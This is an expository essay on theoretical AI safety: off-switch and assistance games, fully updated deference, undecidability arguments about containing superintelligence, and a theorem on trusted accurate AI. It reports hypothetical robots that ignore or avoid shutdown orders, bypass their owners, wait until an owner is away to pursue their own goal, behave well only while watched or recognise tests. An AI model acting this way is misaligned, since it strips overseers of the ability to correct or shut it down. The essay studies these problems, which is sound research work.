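The off-switch game is one of a family of models called *assistance games*, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences, which it must learn from the human's behaviour. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes assistance games in which the robot is uncertain but still can't be corrected, because its designers made a mistake elsewhere.

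In Carey's basic example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely sets of preferences the human has. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54. It is still uncertain about the human's preferences, but the risky action now looks better under both sets, so no instruction can change its choice. In half of these cases the true value is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average over all cases. The human can never gain more than 2, so her expected result is negative whatever she does.

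Carey then gives the human a chance to order a shutdown before the damage occurs. The faulty robot ignores the order, because learning which preferences the human has would not change its calculation. Hard-wiring the robot to obey the order helps. A working robot takes the safe action and earns 1, the human shuts down a faulty one, which earns 0, and the average is 0.9. But a faulty robot avoids the situation in which the order works if it can. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what it would lose by shutting down leaves it almost indifferent, so it will avoid the shutdown button for even a trivial advantage.

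In another of Carey's examples, a safety check fails. The robot first obeys the human for a while and tests whether its model predicts her orders. It takes over only if the predictions are accurate. But its model represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always orders the good one, so the robot's predictions seem perfect, and once it is in charge it always performs the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down again after it takes over.

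These robots are consistent with the theorems, which assume that the robot's beliefs about the human's preferences are correct given the evidence. But a shutdown button is mainly for when something has gone wrong, so Carey argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if much of the rest of the system is faulty. Proofs that depend on a world model written by engineers have a similar weakness.

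### When the robot knows more than its owner

Even a robot with no false beliefs may have reason not to ask. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, describes a game in which the human is perfectly rational but the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. In one example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files. The owner knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

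| Owner's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New version | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the owner should refuse on the old version, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on the new one, where it is worth 2. This plan is worth 1 overall. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the plan is worth 1.75. The best plan for the owner therefore has the assistant bypass her when the code is old.

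Garber and colleagues prove that if one side observes everything the other observes, it can make the decision alone without loss. An AI that sees everything its owner sees therefore never needs to defer. They also found cases in which giving the human more information reduced the AI's deference, and others in which giving the AI less information did so.

The household robot could also get the information it lacks by watching which boxes its owner opens until it knows whether she treasures the papers. Deciding after that would yield 6, as much as deferring to a perfect judge and more than deferring to anyone it thought might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on the robot's access to information as well as on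 how well its confidence matches the facts.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection. Once the robot has learned everything it can about its goal, it has no further reason to defer. A sufficiently intelligent robot would foresee this and could resist shutdown earlier, so that it is still running when it finishes learning.

This would do no harm if the robot reached the right answer. A robot that knew which papers its owner treasured would throw out only the clutter. The danger is that the robot's evidence leads it to a wrong answer that nobody can then correct. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its designers hope that its uncertainty about the colour will make it accept shutdown. It asks them for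 the colour, learns that it is red, and no longer needs them.

### Russell's replies

The same essay records an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who defends the objection. Russell replies that the paperclip AI could arise only if its designers gave zero probability to everything people really want. A sensible prior would give the truth some probability, and the AI would approach it gradually, asking permission and acting cautiously. If it wanted to keep observing instead of shutting down, it would still have a reason to ask whether that was acceptable, unless it was sure of the answer. A slightly wrong result might also be good enough, because an AI whose goal was 0.1% off could still serve people far better than they could serve themselves.

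Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops investigating when gathering more evidence no longer seems worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that with any rule people currently know how to write, the AI's best estimate at that point would be far from human values and disastrous to act on. An AI with a perfect rule would do what people wanted, but it still wouldn't let them edit the rule.

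According to the essay, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that it can't correct. Russell establishes what happens if the prior is good, and Yudkowsky denies that anyone knows how to write a good one. Both could be right, and some developer might still choose a good prior by luck. That robot would behave well, although nobody could have certified in advance that it would.

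According to Arbital, a robot with a bad prior would accept correction only if it believed that its own conclusions would be worse than people's even after it had considered all the evidence, including their attempt to shut it down. But a robot that learned its conclusion was wrong would normally revise it and carry on. Arbital offers no worked-out solution.

Astral Codex Ten also reports the objection that nobody knows how to build assistance games into modern AI systems trained by trial and error. Later work has made progress on this problem. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), AssistanceZero was the first method to solve such games at scale, helping a Minecraft player whose goal could be any of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possibilities. Considering that many goals still helps only if the player's real goal is among them. The robot also needs a good model of the player, because what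 it should infer from one human action depends on how the human would have acted with other goals, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains.

Russell now doubts that machines will ever know exactly what people want. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on an October interview, quotes him as calling this an unattainable goal. If he is right, a machine will always have something left to learn from people, but it would need to recognise this. Carey's faulty robot is unsure which preferences the human has, yet it doesn't know that its formula for the risky action's value might be wrong.

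*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adds a separate reward for keeping the off switch in working order, rather than relying on uncertainty to protect it. The protection no longer depends on what the robot thinks of its owner's judgement, but developers still have to build a system that has this goal.

### "It will know what we meant"

A very intelligent AI would plausibly know that nobody wants a universe of paperclips. An AI that can run a company or win a negotiation must understand people well, including what they leave unsaid, and Russell points out that it could learn from the vast amount people have written and filmed. Optimists often argue that because the AI will know this, it won't make such a crude mistake.

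The best case for the second half is that developers will have less to do, not that intelligence automatically produces good behaviour. They don't need to write down human values if they can direct the system to values it already understands, and even Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. Companies also have strong reasons to get this right. Russell imagines a household robot that cooks the cat for dinner because it doesn't realise the cat has sentimental value, an incident that would ruin the whole industry. Current language models usually respond to what a user evidently means, even when the request is carelessly worded.

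These are good reasons to expect that developers will try to make systems act on what people mean, and that they will often succeed in ordinary use. But a system can know what people mean without acting on it. Russell gives the example of a robot that watches its owner in the morning and learns that she wants coffee. The robot could then want coffee for itself, want her to have coffee, or have some unrelated goal for which the information is useful. Its knowledge of her is the same in all three cases. He concludes that a machine can make terrible decisions if its goals are wrong, however accurate its model of the world is.

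Suppose developers have trained the household robot to keep the attic empty. It learns that its owner treasures the papers and would stop it from throwing them out, so it waits until she is away. Knowing more about what she wants has made it better at pursuing its own goal instead. Commercial pressure might not reveal the problem in time, because a robot that cares about its owner and one that only needs her approval can behave identically while she is watching.

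If the robot's goal is to do what its owner wants, learning more about her wishes generally leads to better actions. The off-switch game assumes this goal by defining the robot's payoff as the value to the human. The theorem therefore can't be evidence that a trained system has such a goal, however well the system understands people.

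## The argument that undecidability makes safe AI impossible

The off-switch theorem gives a guarantee under certain conditions, but other researchers argue that no guarantee is possible for a sufficiently powerful AI. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) concludes that total containment of a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, is impossible in principle. The argument is based on Turing's proof that no single procedure can tell whether any given program will halt. The mathematics behind such arguments is mostly sound, but researchers dispute what it implies about any particular AI system.

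### Rice's theorem and the unsafe function

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is about properties of what programs compute, such as "it answers every input" or "it never outputs the number 7". Such a property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem states that for any non-trivial property, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it. Such a problem is *undecidable*. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which a computer can check by counting.

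Alfonseca and colleagues prove a similar result for harm directly, by showing that a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, explains the proof with a short program like this one:

```
def program(x):
    mystery(x)
    unsafe_function()
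```

Here `mystery` can be any program that does no harm while it runs. If it halts, the computer moves on to the next line and calls the unsafe function. If it runs for ever, the computer never reaches that line, so the whole program is safe. A checker that could correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe could therefore determine whether any given program halts. Since that is impossible, no such checker exists.

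To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program and can perform at least one harmful action. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would have to solve the halting problem.

This definition requires the strategy to approve every safe program and block every unsafe one. A guard could instead approve only the programs it can prove safe and block the rest. Its only mistakes would be blocking some safe programs. Alfonseca and colleagues write that people must accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" at best, but their proof allows all the errors to be of this kind. The guard's usefulness would depend on how many useful programs it could approve, which the theorem doesn't determine.

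### Four claims about a program

People who cite these results often move between four claims:

- *No universal checker*: no algorithm correctly sorts all programs into safe and unsafe.
- *No possible proof*: no proof exists that this program is safe.
- *No known proof*: nobody has a proof that this program is safe.
- *Danger*: this program is unsafe.

The reduction proves only that no algorithm can check every program for safety. CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. This program is safe, a proof of its safety exists, and we have that proof, so none of the other claims follows from the reduction.

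A program can also be safe even if its safety can't be proved from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) describes a program that works through every statement provable in ZFC and halts if it finds a contradiction, such as a proof that 0 = 1. Suppose it called the unsafe function instead of halting. If ZFC is consistent, the program never finds a contradiction, so it is safe. But if ZFC could prove the program safe, it could also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if ZFC is consistent.

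Someone who accepts stronger axioms can still prove this program safe. Anyone who relies on safety proofs in ZFC already assumes that ZFC is consistent, because an inconsistent system would prove every program safe, including dangerous ones. They therefore have as much reason to trust this program as one proved safe in ZFC.

A proof can also exist before anyone finds it. Yedidia and Aaronson designed another program that halts only if it finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the prime numbers. Suppose that it, too, calls the unsafe function when it finds one. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of the hypothesis, written in the language of the proof-checking program Lean. The communities that work on Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*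 (2026), after dozens of people had reproduced the same proof file and several independent checkers had accepted it. The program had been safe all along, but for years nobody could prove it.

| Program | Is it safe? | Does a proof of its safety exist? | Do people have one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints a line and stops | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acts unsafely if it finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Yes | Since November 2026 |
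| Acts unsafely if it finds a contradiction in ZFC | Yes, if ZFC is consistent | Not in ZFC, if ZFC is consistent | Only from stronger axioms |
| Calls the unsafe function at once | No | No | No |

Alfonseca and colleagues used unsolved cases to illustrate how hard containment would be. A *busy beaver* is the machine that takes the most steps before halting, among all simple machines with the same number of internal states. When they wrote, nobody had proved which five-state machine was the busy beaver. About 40 machines seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved that they did. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since settled the question with a computer-checked proof that determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps.

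Alfonseca and colleagues expect a superintelligence to be harder to check than these machines because it would have far more states. The busy beaver problem gets harder without limit as the number of states grows. Yedidia and Aaronson built a machine with 7,910 states that ZFC cannot prove runs forever, assuming a somewhat stronger set theory is consistent. But solving the busy beaver problem requires determining whether each machine of a given size halts, including the hardest ones. A developer needs to prove only one program safe and can choose which. A program with a million lines that each print a word is much longer than the search for a contradiction in ZFC, but it is trivial to prove safe.

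### The reply from Cambridge

CSER wrote its reply because many popular summaries had presented the 2021 paper as showing that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. CSER argues that the theorem applies to arbitrary programs, while engineers work on particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers routinely predict what their programs will do, and researchers have proved that an operating system correctly implements its design. Developers can also write programs to be easier to verify. According to CSER, writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

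CSER regards the unintended consequences of complex programs as a serious source of risk, and does not claim that advanced AI will be easy to predict. Its reply refutes an argument that safety is impossible, but gives no evidence that any system is safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept part of this. They write that the halting theorem does not prevent people from predicting that some programs will halt, and that people use smartphones every day without a proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, partly because machine learning makes a system's eventual behaviour harder to anticipate. This doubt is reasonable, but it is based on how such a machine might behave, not on Rice's theorem.

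### Systems that can run any program

The assumption that a superintelligence can run any program is meant to block the Cambridge reply. If it can, a guarantee about the machine seems to require a guarantee about every program it might run. The assumption is plausible, since AI agents already write and run their own code. Alfonseca and colleagues add that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, works only for restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They consider it useless for a machine that takes in the state of the world and works on problems like epidemics and poverty.

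CSER answers that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that a capable system would have little reason to run most of them. A person with pencil and paper can also work through any program step by step, but has reasons for choosing which programs to work through.

Even if a system runs arbitrary programs, some of its properties may be provable. Suppose an assistant runs whatever code its users supply on a sealed computer with no network connection, and stops it after ten seconds. No algorithm can determine, for every piece of code, whether it would eventually have finished without the time limit. But engineers can show that the code won't send an email, provided that the hardware works as described, because the computer has no means of sending one. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* (Hernández-Espinosa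 and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent version of the argument, using Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. Even if this is right, the unpredictable behaviour may not be what makes a system dangerous.

Sealing the computer, however, limits what the assistant can do, and its answers could still do harm through the people who read them. Alfonseca and colleagues mention the risk that a machine confined to answering questions could manipulate its users. Ruling this out would require a formal definition of manipulation, which is hard to write for reasons unrelated to Rice's theorem.

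### Networks that nobody designed for proof

The Cambridge advice to design for verification doesn't fit the way developers currently build AI. They train a neural network and only afterwards try to understand how it works. The LessWrong essay *Design, Implement and Verify* argues that there is no point in trying to verify an arbitrarily complex, opaque network after training. Ordinary programmers get around Rice's theorem because they develop a program together with their understanding of why it works.

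One commenter replied that the same reasoning would apply to adding two numbers. No algorithm can recognise every program that adds correctly, but people still verify calculators. The theorem doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes returns "I don't know". Neural networks also have structure that arbitrary programs lack.

The commenter is right that Rice's theorem does not make trained networks unverifiable. The essay's practical concern remains, because nobody has proved that a current frontier model is safe, and a network's structure helps only if someone finds a way to use it in a proof. But that concern is about which proofs people have found so far, and better methods could produce new ones, as they did for the five-state machines.

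### Machines that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can check every AI. They propose building systems from parts with proven properties and making sure the systems always halt.

Their method requires a *judge*, a program that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. A standard neural network performs a fixed number of operations on an input of fixed length. If the input has *L* bits, a tester could run the network on all 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible inputs and give every output to the judge. Whether the judge would accept every output is therefore decidable, but the test would take far too long to run. Forty characters of text take up about 320 bits, so there are 2<sup>320</sup>, or roughly 10<sup>96</sup>, possible inputs, far more than the number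 of atoms in the observable universe.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge while the system is in use and replacing every output it rejects with an acceptable default. The system then always satisfies the judge, whatever the network outputs. The difficulty is then to define the judge correctly. They also point out that developers could use the same procedure to build a provably misaligned machine. Guaranteed halting makes it possible in principle to find out whether a system is aligned, but doesn't ensure that it is.

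Agents complicate this proposal because they call a language model repeatedly and feed its outputs back to it. The loop can run for ever even if every call halts. Melo and colleagues would add a counter, or a similar mechanism, that forces the whole system into a final state after a limited number of steps.

Safety can be undecidable even for programs that always halt. Consider a program that receives a number *n*, runs the mystery program for *n* steps, and calls the unsafe function if the mystery program has halted by then. This program halts on every input, but it is safe on every input only if the mystery program never halts. No algorithm can therefore check all programs of this kind. The neural network in the example avoids this problem because its inputs have a fixed length, which leaves only finitely many cases.

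### Gumbau Mezquita's objection

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that undecidability remains a problem even if AI is limited to finite machines that halt. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can determine, for every statement of a standard logical language, whether it is true in all finite structures. Exhaustive search can settle whether a particular finite system is safe, but no algorithm can settle in general whether a safety property holds across all finite systems of any size. Gumbau Mezquita thinks that an AI that rewrites itself needs a guarantee covering all these systems, because no one knows which one it will become.

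However, a computer with a known amount of memory cannot become a system of unlimited size. It has a finite number of possible configurations, so the question is still decidable in principle. The objection is stronger against an AI that can keep acquiring new hardware.

Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking even one finite system can take impossibly long in the worst case. Chess has about 10<sup>44</sup> positions, too many for any computer to examine. But we can sometimes prove that something is true of every position without examining each one. For example, neither player can have more than eight pawns, because each starts with eight and no move adds one.

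The first six of the paper's nine theorems, which include Rice's and Gödel's, concern fixed systems. They limit what verifiers and formal systems can do when they have to handle every program, mathematical statement or finite machine. None of them shows that a particular AI has no safety proof. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that safety is decidable for "any specific, fixed finite structure".

### Programs that rewrite themselves

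The seventh theorem applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. An update rule takes a program and produces its next version. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the update will change its status as safe or unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is no longer general.

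This conclusion does not follow, because the theorem is again about a method for every program. A small example meets all its conditions. Let each program take a number and return a number, and call a program safe if it answers every input. The update rule looks at the program's answer to the input 0:

- If that answer is even, the next version adds 2 to all the program's answers.
- If it is odd or never comes, the next version never answers anything.

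The rule turns some safe programs, such as the one that always answers 1, into unsafe ones. But if we start with the program that always answers 0, the next version always answers 2 and the one after that always answers 4. Whenever a version gives the same even number for every input, its successor gives the next even number for every input. This proves that all future versions are safe, even though the program never stops changing.

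This program is not a general AI, but it shows that continual change does not rule out a lasting certificate. Gumbau Mezquita also acknowledges that the theorem may not apply if designers restrict an AI to a fixed set of permitted changes, which would make it less able to improve itself. An AI restricted in this way could keep changing and remain certifiable. Refusing to call such an AI general because its changes are restricted would make the conclusion true by definition.

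Developers could also check each new version before it runs. The update rule is computable, so they can work out the new version's code while the old version is still operating. Gumbau Mezquita claims that this check can't happen before the change, but the new version is a fixed program, and if it is also finite, the paper's concession about fixed, finite programs applies to it. The theorem rules out any single method that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out a successful check of the next version. The check might take too long to be practical, and the old version would have to stay in use until the check was finished.

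Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having one AI supervise another doesn't help. A weaker supervisor would miss some violations, while an equally capable one would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. The argument about weaker supervisors assumes that they see only how the AI responds to a limited set of inputs. An AI could respond safely to those inputs and unsafely to all others. This is a real limit on testing, and it matters for models that can recognise a test.

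But a supervisor can also check a proof about the AI's code without being as capable as whoever found the proof. The programs that checked Alpöge's 17 million lines could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis. A supervisor could similarly require an AI to supply a proof that an action is safe before taking it, although this would prevent the AI from taking safe actions that it couldn't prove safe.

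Gumbau Mezquita states that none of these theorems shows that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe. But the paper wrongly concludes from the lack of a universal checker that no general AI could have a lasting proof of safety. The theorems do rule out an automatic checker that gives a correct verdict on every AI and all its future versions. It remains an open question whether someone can design one general AI together with a proof that it is safe.

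## The theorem that an accurate and trusted AI cannot match human reasoning

Even if no checker works for every program, people could still build an AI that is always right when it gives an answer, and rely on it. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2026) proves that if an AI never gives a wrong answer, and people assume that it never does, then those people can solve a problem that the AI cannot. The mathematics is close to Gödel's and Turing's. The paper's new element is that it defines trust separately from accuracy, so readers can see where the proof uses each.

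### Three definitions

The AI receives problems, such as whether a given program halts on every input. It either answers or abstains by outputting "don't know".

- *Accurate*: every answer the AI gives is correct, though it may abstain as often as it likes. If it answers partly at random, any answer that has a chance above zero must be correct.
- *Trusted*: everyone in some group of people assumes that the AI is accurate.
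- *Human-level*: whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the AI has at least some chance of solving it too.

Accuracy is a fact about the system, and trust is an attitude people have towards it. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that neither implies the other. An AI may be accurate even though the available tests and proofs are too weak to show it, and people may trust an inaccurate AI because they tested it incompletely. The theorem applies whether trust comes from a proof, from testing or from both.

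The definition of human-level is so demanding that an AI could outperform every mathematician and still fail it by missing a single problem that has a known proof. Panigrahy and Sharan defend the definition with a comparison to chess, arguing that an AI would lack some part of human cognition if it could not solve certain positions that most players could. But such positions would expose a weakness in how the AI plays chess, whereas the problem in their proof is built around the particular AI that has to solve it.

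The first version of the paper, from 2025, used "safe" for accurate and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for human-level, and concluded that safety, trust and AGI are incompatible. The central argument was the same, but readers could take that conclusion to mean that a powerful AI can't be both harmless and trustworthy. Under the paper's definition of "safe", an AI could be safe while giving correct instructions for making nerve gas, but a single harmless mistake would make it unsafe. The published wording is closer to what the theorem establishes, although "cannot be human-level" still suggests that the AI falls short of humans in general, when failing to solve one problem is enough for it not to count as human-level.

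### A program that does the opposite

The simplest form of the proof concerns an AI, A, that always produces an output and always gives the same output for the same question. As in the proof about the halting problem, a programmer writes a program that asks A about itself and does the opposite:

```
def program():
    if A(program) == "always halts":
        loop_forever()
    else:
        stop()
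```

If A answered "always halts", the program would loop forever and the answer would be false, so an accurate A never gives this answer. The program stops after any other output, so it always halts. The answer "does not always halt" would therefore also be false, and A can only answer "don't know".

This proves that if A is accurate, the program always halts, but A cannot output that it does. People who trust A assume that it is accurate, so they can conclude that the program halts. They have solved a problem that A can't, so by the definition A is not human-level.

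The full proof also covers an AI that may run for ever or answer at random. Here the program receives another program, P, and a complete record of one run of A on P. It first checks whether the record is genuine, which takes a finite time. If it is genuine and ends with A answering that P always halts, the program runs P on the same input and outputs something different from P's output. Otherwise it outputs 0. If A is accurate, P always halts whenever A answers that it does, so this program also halts on every input.

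Suppose that A had certified this program. Someone could then give the program its own text and the record of the run in which A certified it. The program would have to halt with an output different from its own output, which is impossible. An accurate A therefore never certifies the program, even by chance.

Panigrahy and Sharan state this last step as a lemma about any AI, accurate or not. That is too strong. An AI that answers "always halts" to every question will certify this program too. Given its own text and the record, the program will call itself over and over and never output anything, so no contradiction arises. The theorem is unaffected because it assumes accuracy.

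### Whether the people have proved anything more

A may be able to follow the same reasoning. Just as a consistent formal system can prove "if this system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true", A might derive "if A is accurate, the program always halts". The people who trust A also have the premise that A is accurate, which they assume by the definition of trust.

If people have no grounds for assuming that A is accurate, they have proved only the same implication as A. Their conclusion is true, because the theorem concerns only AIs that are in fact accurate. But the definition of human-level requires a *provably* correct solution, and assuming a true premise does not prove it. In that case, the theorem lets people use a premise that the AI may not use.

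The comparison is fairer if the people have established A's accuracy independently, for example with stronger axioms than A uses. In that case, they have proved that the program halts. Chalmers (1995) makes a similar distinction between inside and outside resources in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. He argues that a formal system could learn from outside that it is consistent, and that a contradiction would arise only if it had to find this out unaided. On this reading the theorem is informative, but it separates A from outsiders, not AI from humans. A second AI with the same proof of A's accuracy could solve A's problem just as well as the people could.

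In the simplest version, people don't need to trust A, because they can settle the question by running the program. The program calls A, A outputs "don't know", and the program stops. Trust matters in the full version, where the program has infinitely many possible inputs and nobody can try them all.

A might correctly predict that it will output "don't know" and that the program will therefore halt. It still can't answer "always halts", because giving that answer would make it false. A person who has to answer yes or no to "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" has the same difficulty. The theorem limits what A can truthfully answer and leaves open what A believes. If A believes that the program halts, "don't know" is not honest, though Panigrahy and Sharan count it as abstaining rather than a false claim.

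In the simple version, a trivial change to the program lets A give the answer. If someone adds a comment to a copy of the program, and the copy still queries A about the original, A can truthfully answer that the copy always halts, because that answer doesn't affect what the copy does. The full version prevents this by treating every program it receives the same way, including altered copies of itself.

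The definitions also imply that A could become human-level merely because everyone stopped trusting it. Its code and its answers would stay the same, but people might no longer be able to prove that the program halts.

### When the trusted AI is wrong

Suppose A is inaccurate and answers "always halts" about the simple program. The program then runs forever. People who trust A, and who haven't seen its answer, will reason as before and conclude that the program halts. Each step follows from the one before, but the conclusion is false because it rests on the false premise that A is accurate.

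| Is A accurate? | Do people trust it? | A's output | What the program does | What people conclude from the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "Don't know" | Halts | It halts, which is true |
| Yes | No | "Don't know" | Halts | It halts *if* A is accurate |
| No, it is wrong about this program | Yes | "Always halts" | Runs for ever | It halts, which is false |
| No, it is wrong only about other programs | Yes | "Don't know" | Halts | It halts, which is true although their premise is false |

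The people who trust A reason identically in three of these cases, so they need evidence about A to tell which case they are in. Seeing A's output would help when A is wrong about this program, because anyone who reads the code can then work out that the program loops and that A has made a mistake. A correct conclusion would not confirm that A is accurate, as the last row shows.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to the other properties that Rice's theorem covers, including whether a program ever enters a harmful state. The program now runs A on itself and does harm only if A certifies it as harmless. They assume that A always produces an output and does no harm while checking. An accurate A will not certify the program, which is therefore harmless. People who trust A can work this out themselves, and at most they lose the use of one harmless program. If A wrongly certifies the program,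 people who trust A may run it, and it will do harm. In this example, mistaken trust is much worse than the limitation that the theorem places on accurate systems.

### Giving the AI the missing premise

Developers might try to remove the gap by letting the AI assume that A is accurate. The result depends on whether that AI is A itself or a successor.

Let A2 be a new system that has all of A's answers and also assumes that A is accurate. A2 can correctly answer that A's program always halts, since that program asks A and not A2. But someone can now write a program that asks A2, and the same construction applies to every later version, so each version has a program it cannot answer correctly. Panigrahy and Sharan make this reply to the suggestion that developers could train a new version to solve the old problem.

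Their reply is right about each version, but it doesn't identify one problem that every version fails to solve. It also requires people to trust the new version. If A2 only adds one correct answer to A's, its accuracy follows from A's. But if developers retrain A, they may change its answers to other questions, and the evidence that supported trust in A may no longer apply.

Suppose that A assumes its *own* accuracy and gives every answer that follows from that assumption. It derives that the program halts and answers "always halts", which causes the program to loop. A may have been accurate until then, but relying on the assumption led it to give a wrong answer, so the assumption is now false.

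Chalmers gives a more general proof, an adaptation of a result by Löb that Daryl McCullough suggested to him. It concerns a reasoner that is certain of its own consistency. The reasoner can do basic arithmetic, draws ordinary inferences and can tell what it believes. Using Gödel's method, Chalmers constructs a sentence S that amounts to "I do not believe S". The reasoner can then argue as follows:

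1. If I believed S, I would also believe that I believe S.
2. S states that I don't believe it, so I would believe a contradiction.
3. I am certain that I never believe a contradiction, so I don't believe S.
4. That is exactly what S states, so S is true.

In reaching step 4, the reasoner came to believe S, so by step 2 it believes a contradiction. It has become inconsistent because it was certain of its own consistency. The proof does not require the reasoner to be a machine. Chalmers concludes that people's reasoning may be sound, but they can't know this "unassailably". The proof does not apply to a reasoner that only considers its own consistency very likely.

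### The Lucas-Penrose argument

Chalmers was responding to the physicist Roger Penrose, who had used Gödel's theorem to argue that no computer can reproduce human thought. *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, by the philosopher Lucas (1961), gives the best-known earlier version of this argument. Lucas argues that a machine follows a definite set of rules, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true correspond to the theorems of some formal system. If that system is consistent, the machine can't produce the system's Gödel sentence. A person can see that this sentence is true, so Lucas concludes that no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

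Lucas argues that adding the Gödel sentence to the machine doesn't help, because the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Turing had already dismissed this kind of victory as a "petty triumph" over one machine at a time. Lucas replies that one at a time is enough, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must mean some particular machine, and he claims he can show that the mind is not whichever one they propose.

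The standard objection concerns the step at which the person sees that the Gödel sentence is true. Gödel's theorem establishes only that the sentence is true if the machine is consistent. Lucas accepts this, and writes that "there is no absolute proof" of the machine's consistency. If a person were a consistent machine, then by Gödel's second theorem she could prove that the sentence is true if the machine is consistent, but she could not prove the sentence itself. The machine that Lucas claims she surpasses has the same limitation, so her inability to prove the sentence would not show that she isn't a machine.

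Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem doesn't apply. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them, and that a truly inconsistent system would assert anything. He also argued that people must assume their own consistency to think at all. The natural reply to this last point, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, is that people might have to assume they are consistent and still be inconsistent.

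The encyclopedia also describes two objections that don't depend on people being inconsistent. Paul Benacerraf argued that the formal system behind a human mind might be so complicated that nobody could ever write down its Gödel sentence. C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Other people can see that it is true and assert it, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. This hardly shows that their minds differ in kind from his. The philosopher Raatikainen lists Putnam, George Boolos, Martin Davis, Solomon Feferman and Stewart Shapiro among those who have argued that such uses of Gödel's theorems are flawed.

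Panigrahy and Sharan describe their claim as narrower than that of Lucas and Penrose. They argue that people who trust an accurate AI can solve some problem that it can't, not that people surpass every possible machine. Lucas has to establish that the machine is consistent, whereas Panigrahy and Sharan assume that the AI is accurate and that people, because they trust it, can use its accuracy as a premise. This avoids the standard objection, but it also means the theorem provides no evidence that people have a special ability to recognise sound reasoning.

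In a version of Whiteley's example, the program asks Alice, an accurate mathematician, instead of an AI. Her colleague Bob trusts her and concludes that the program halts, but Alice can't truthfully answer that it does. By the same standard, Alice would not be capable of human-level reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that human reasoning is limited and prone to error, and write that they are not arguing that it is strictly superior.

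### Time limits and calibrated answers

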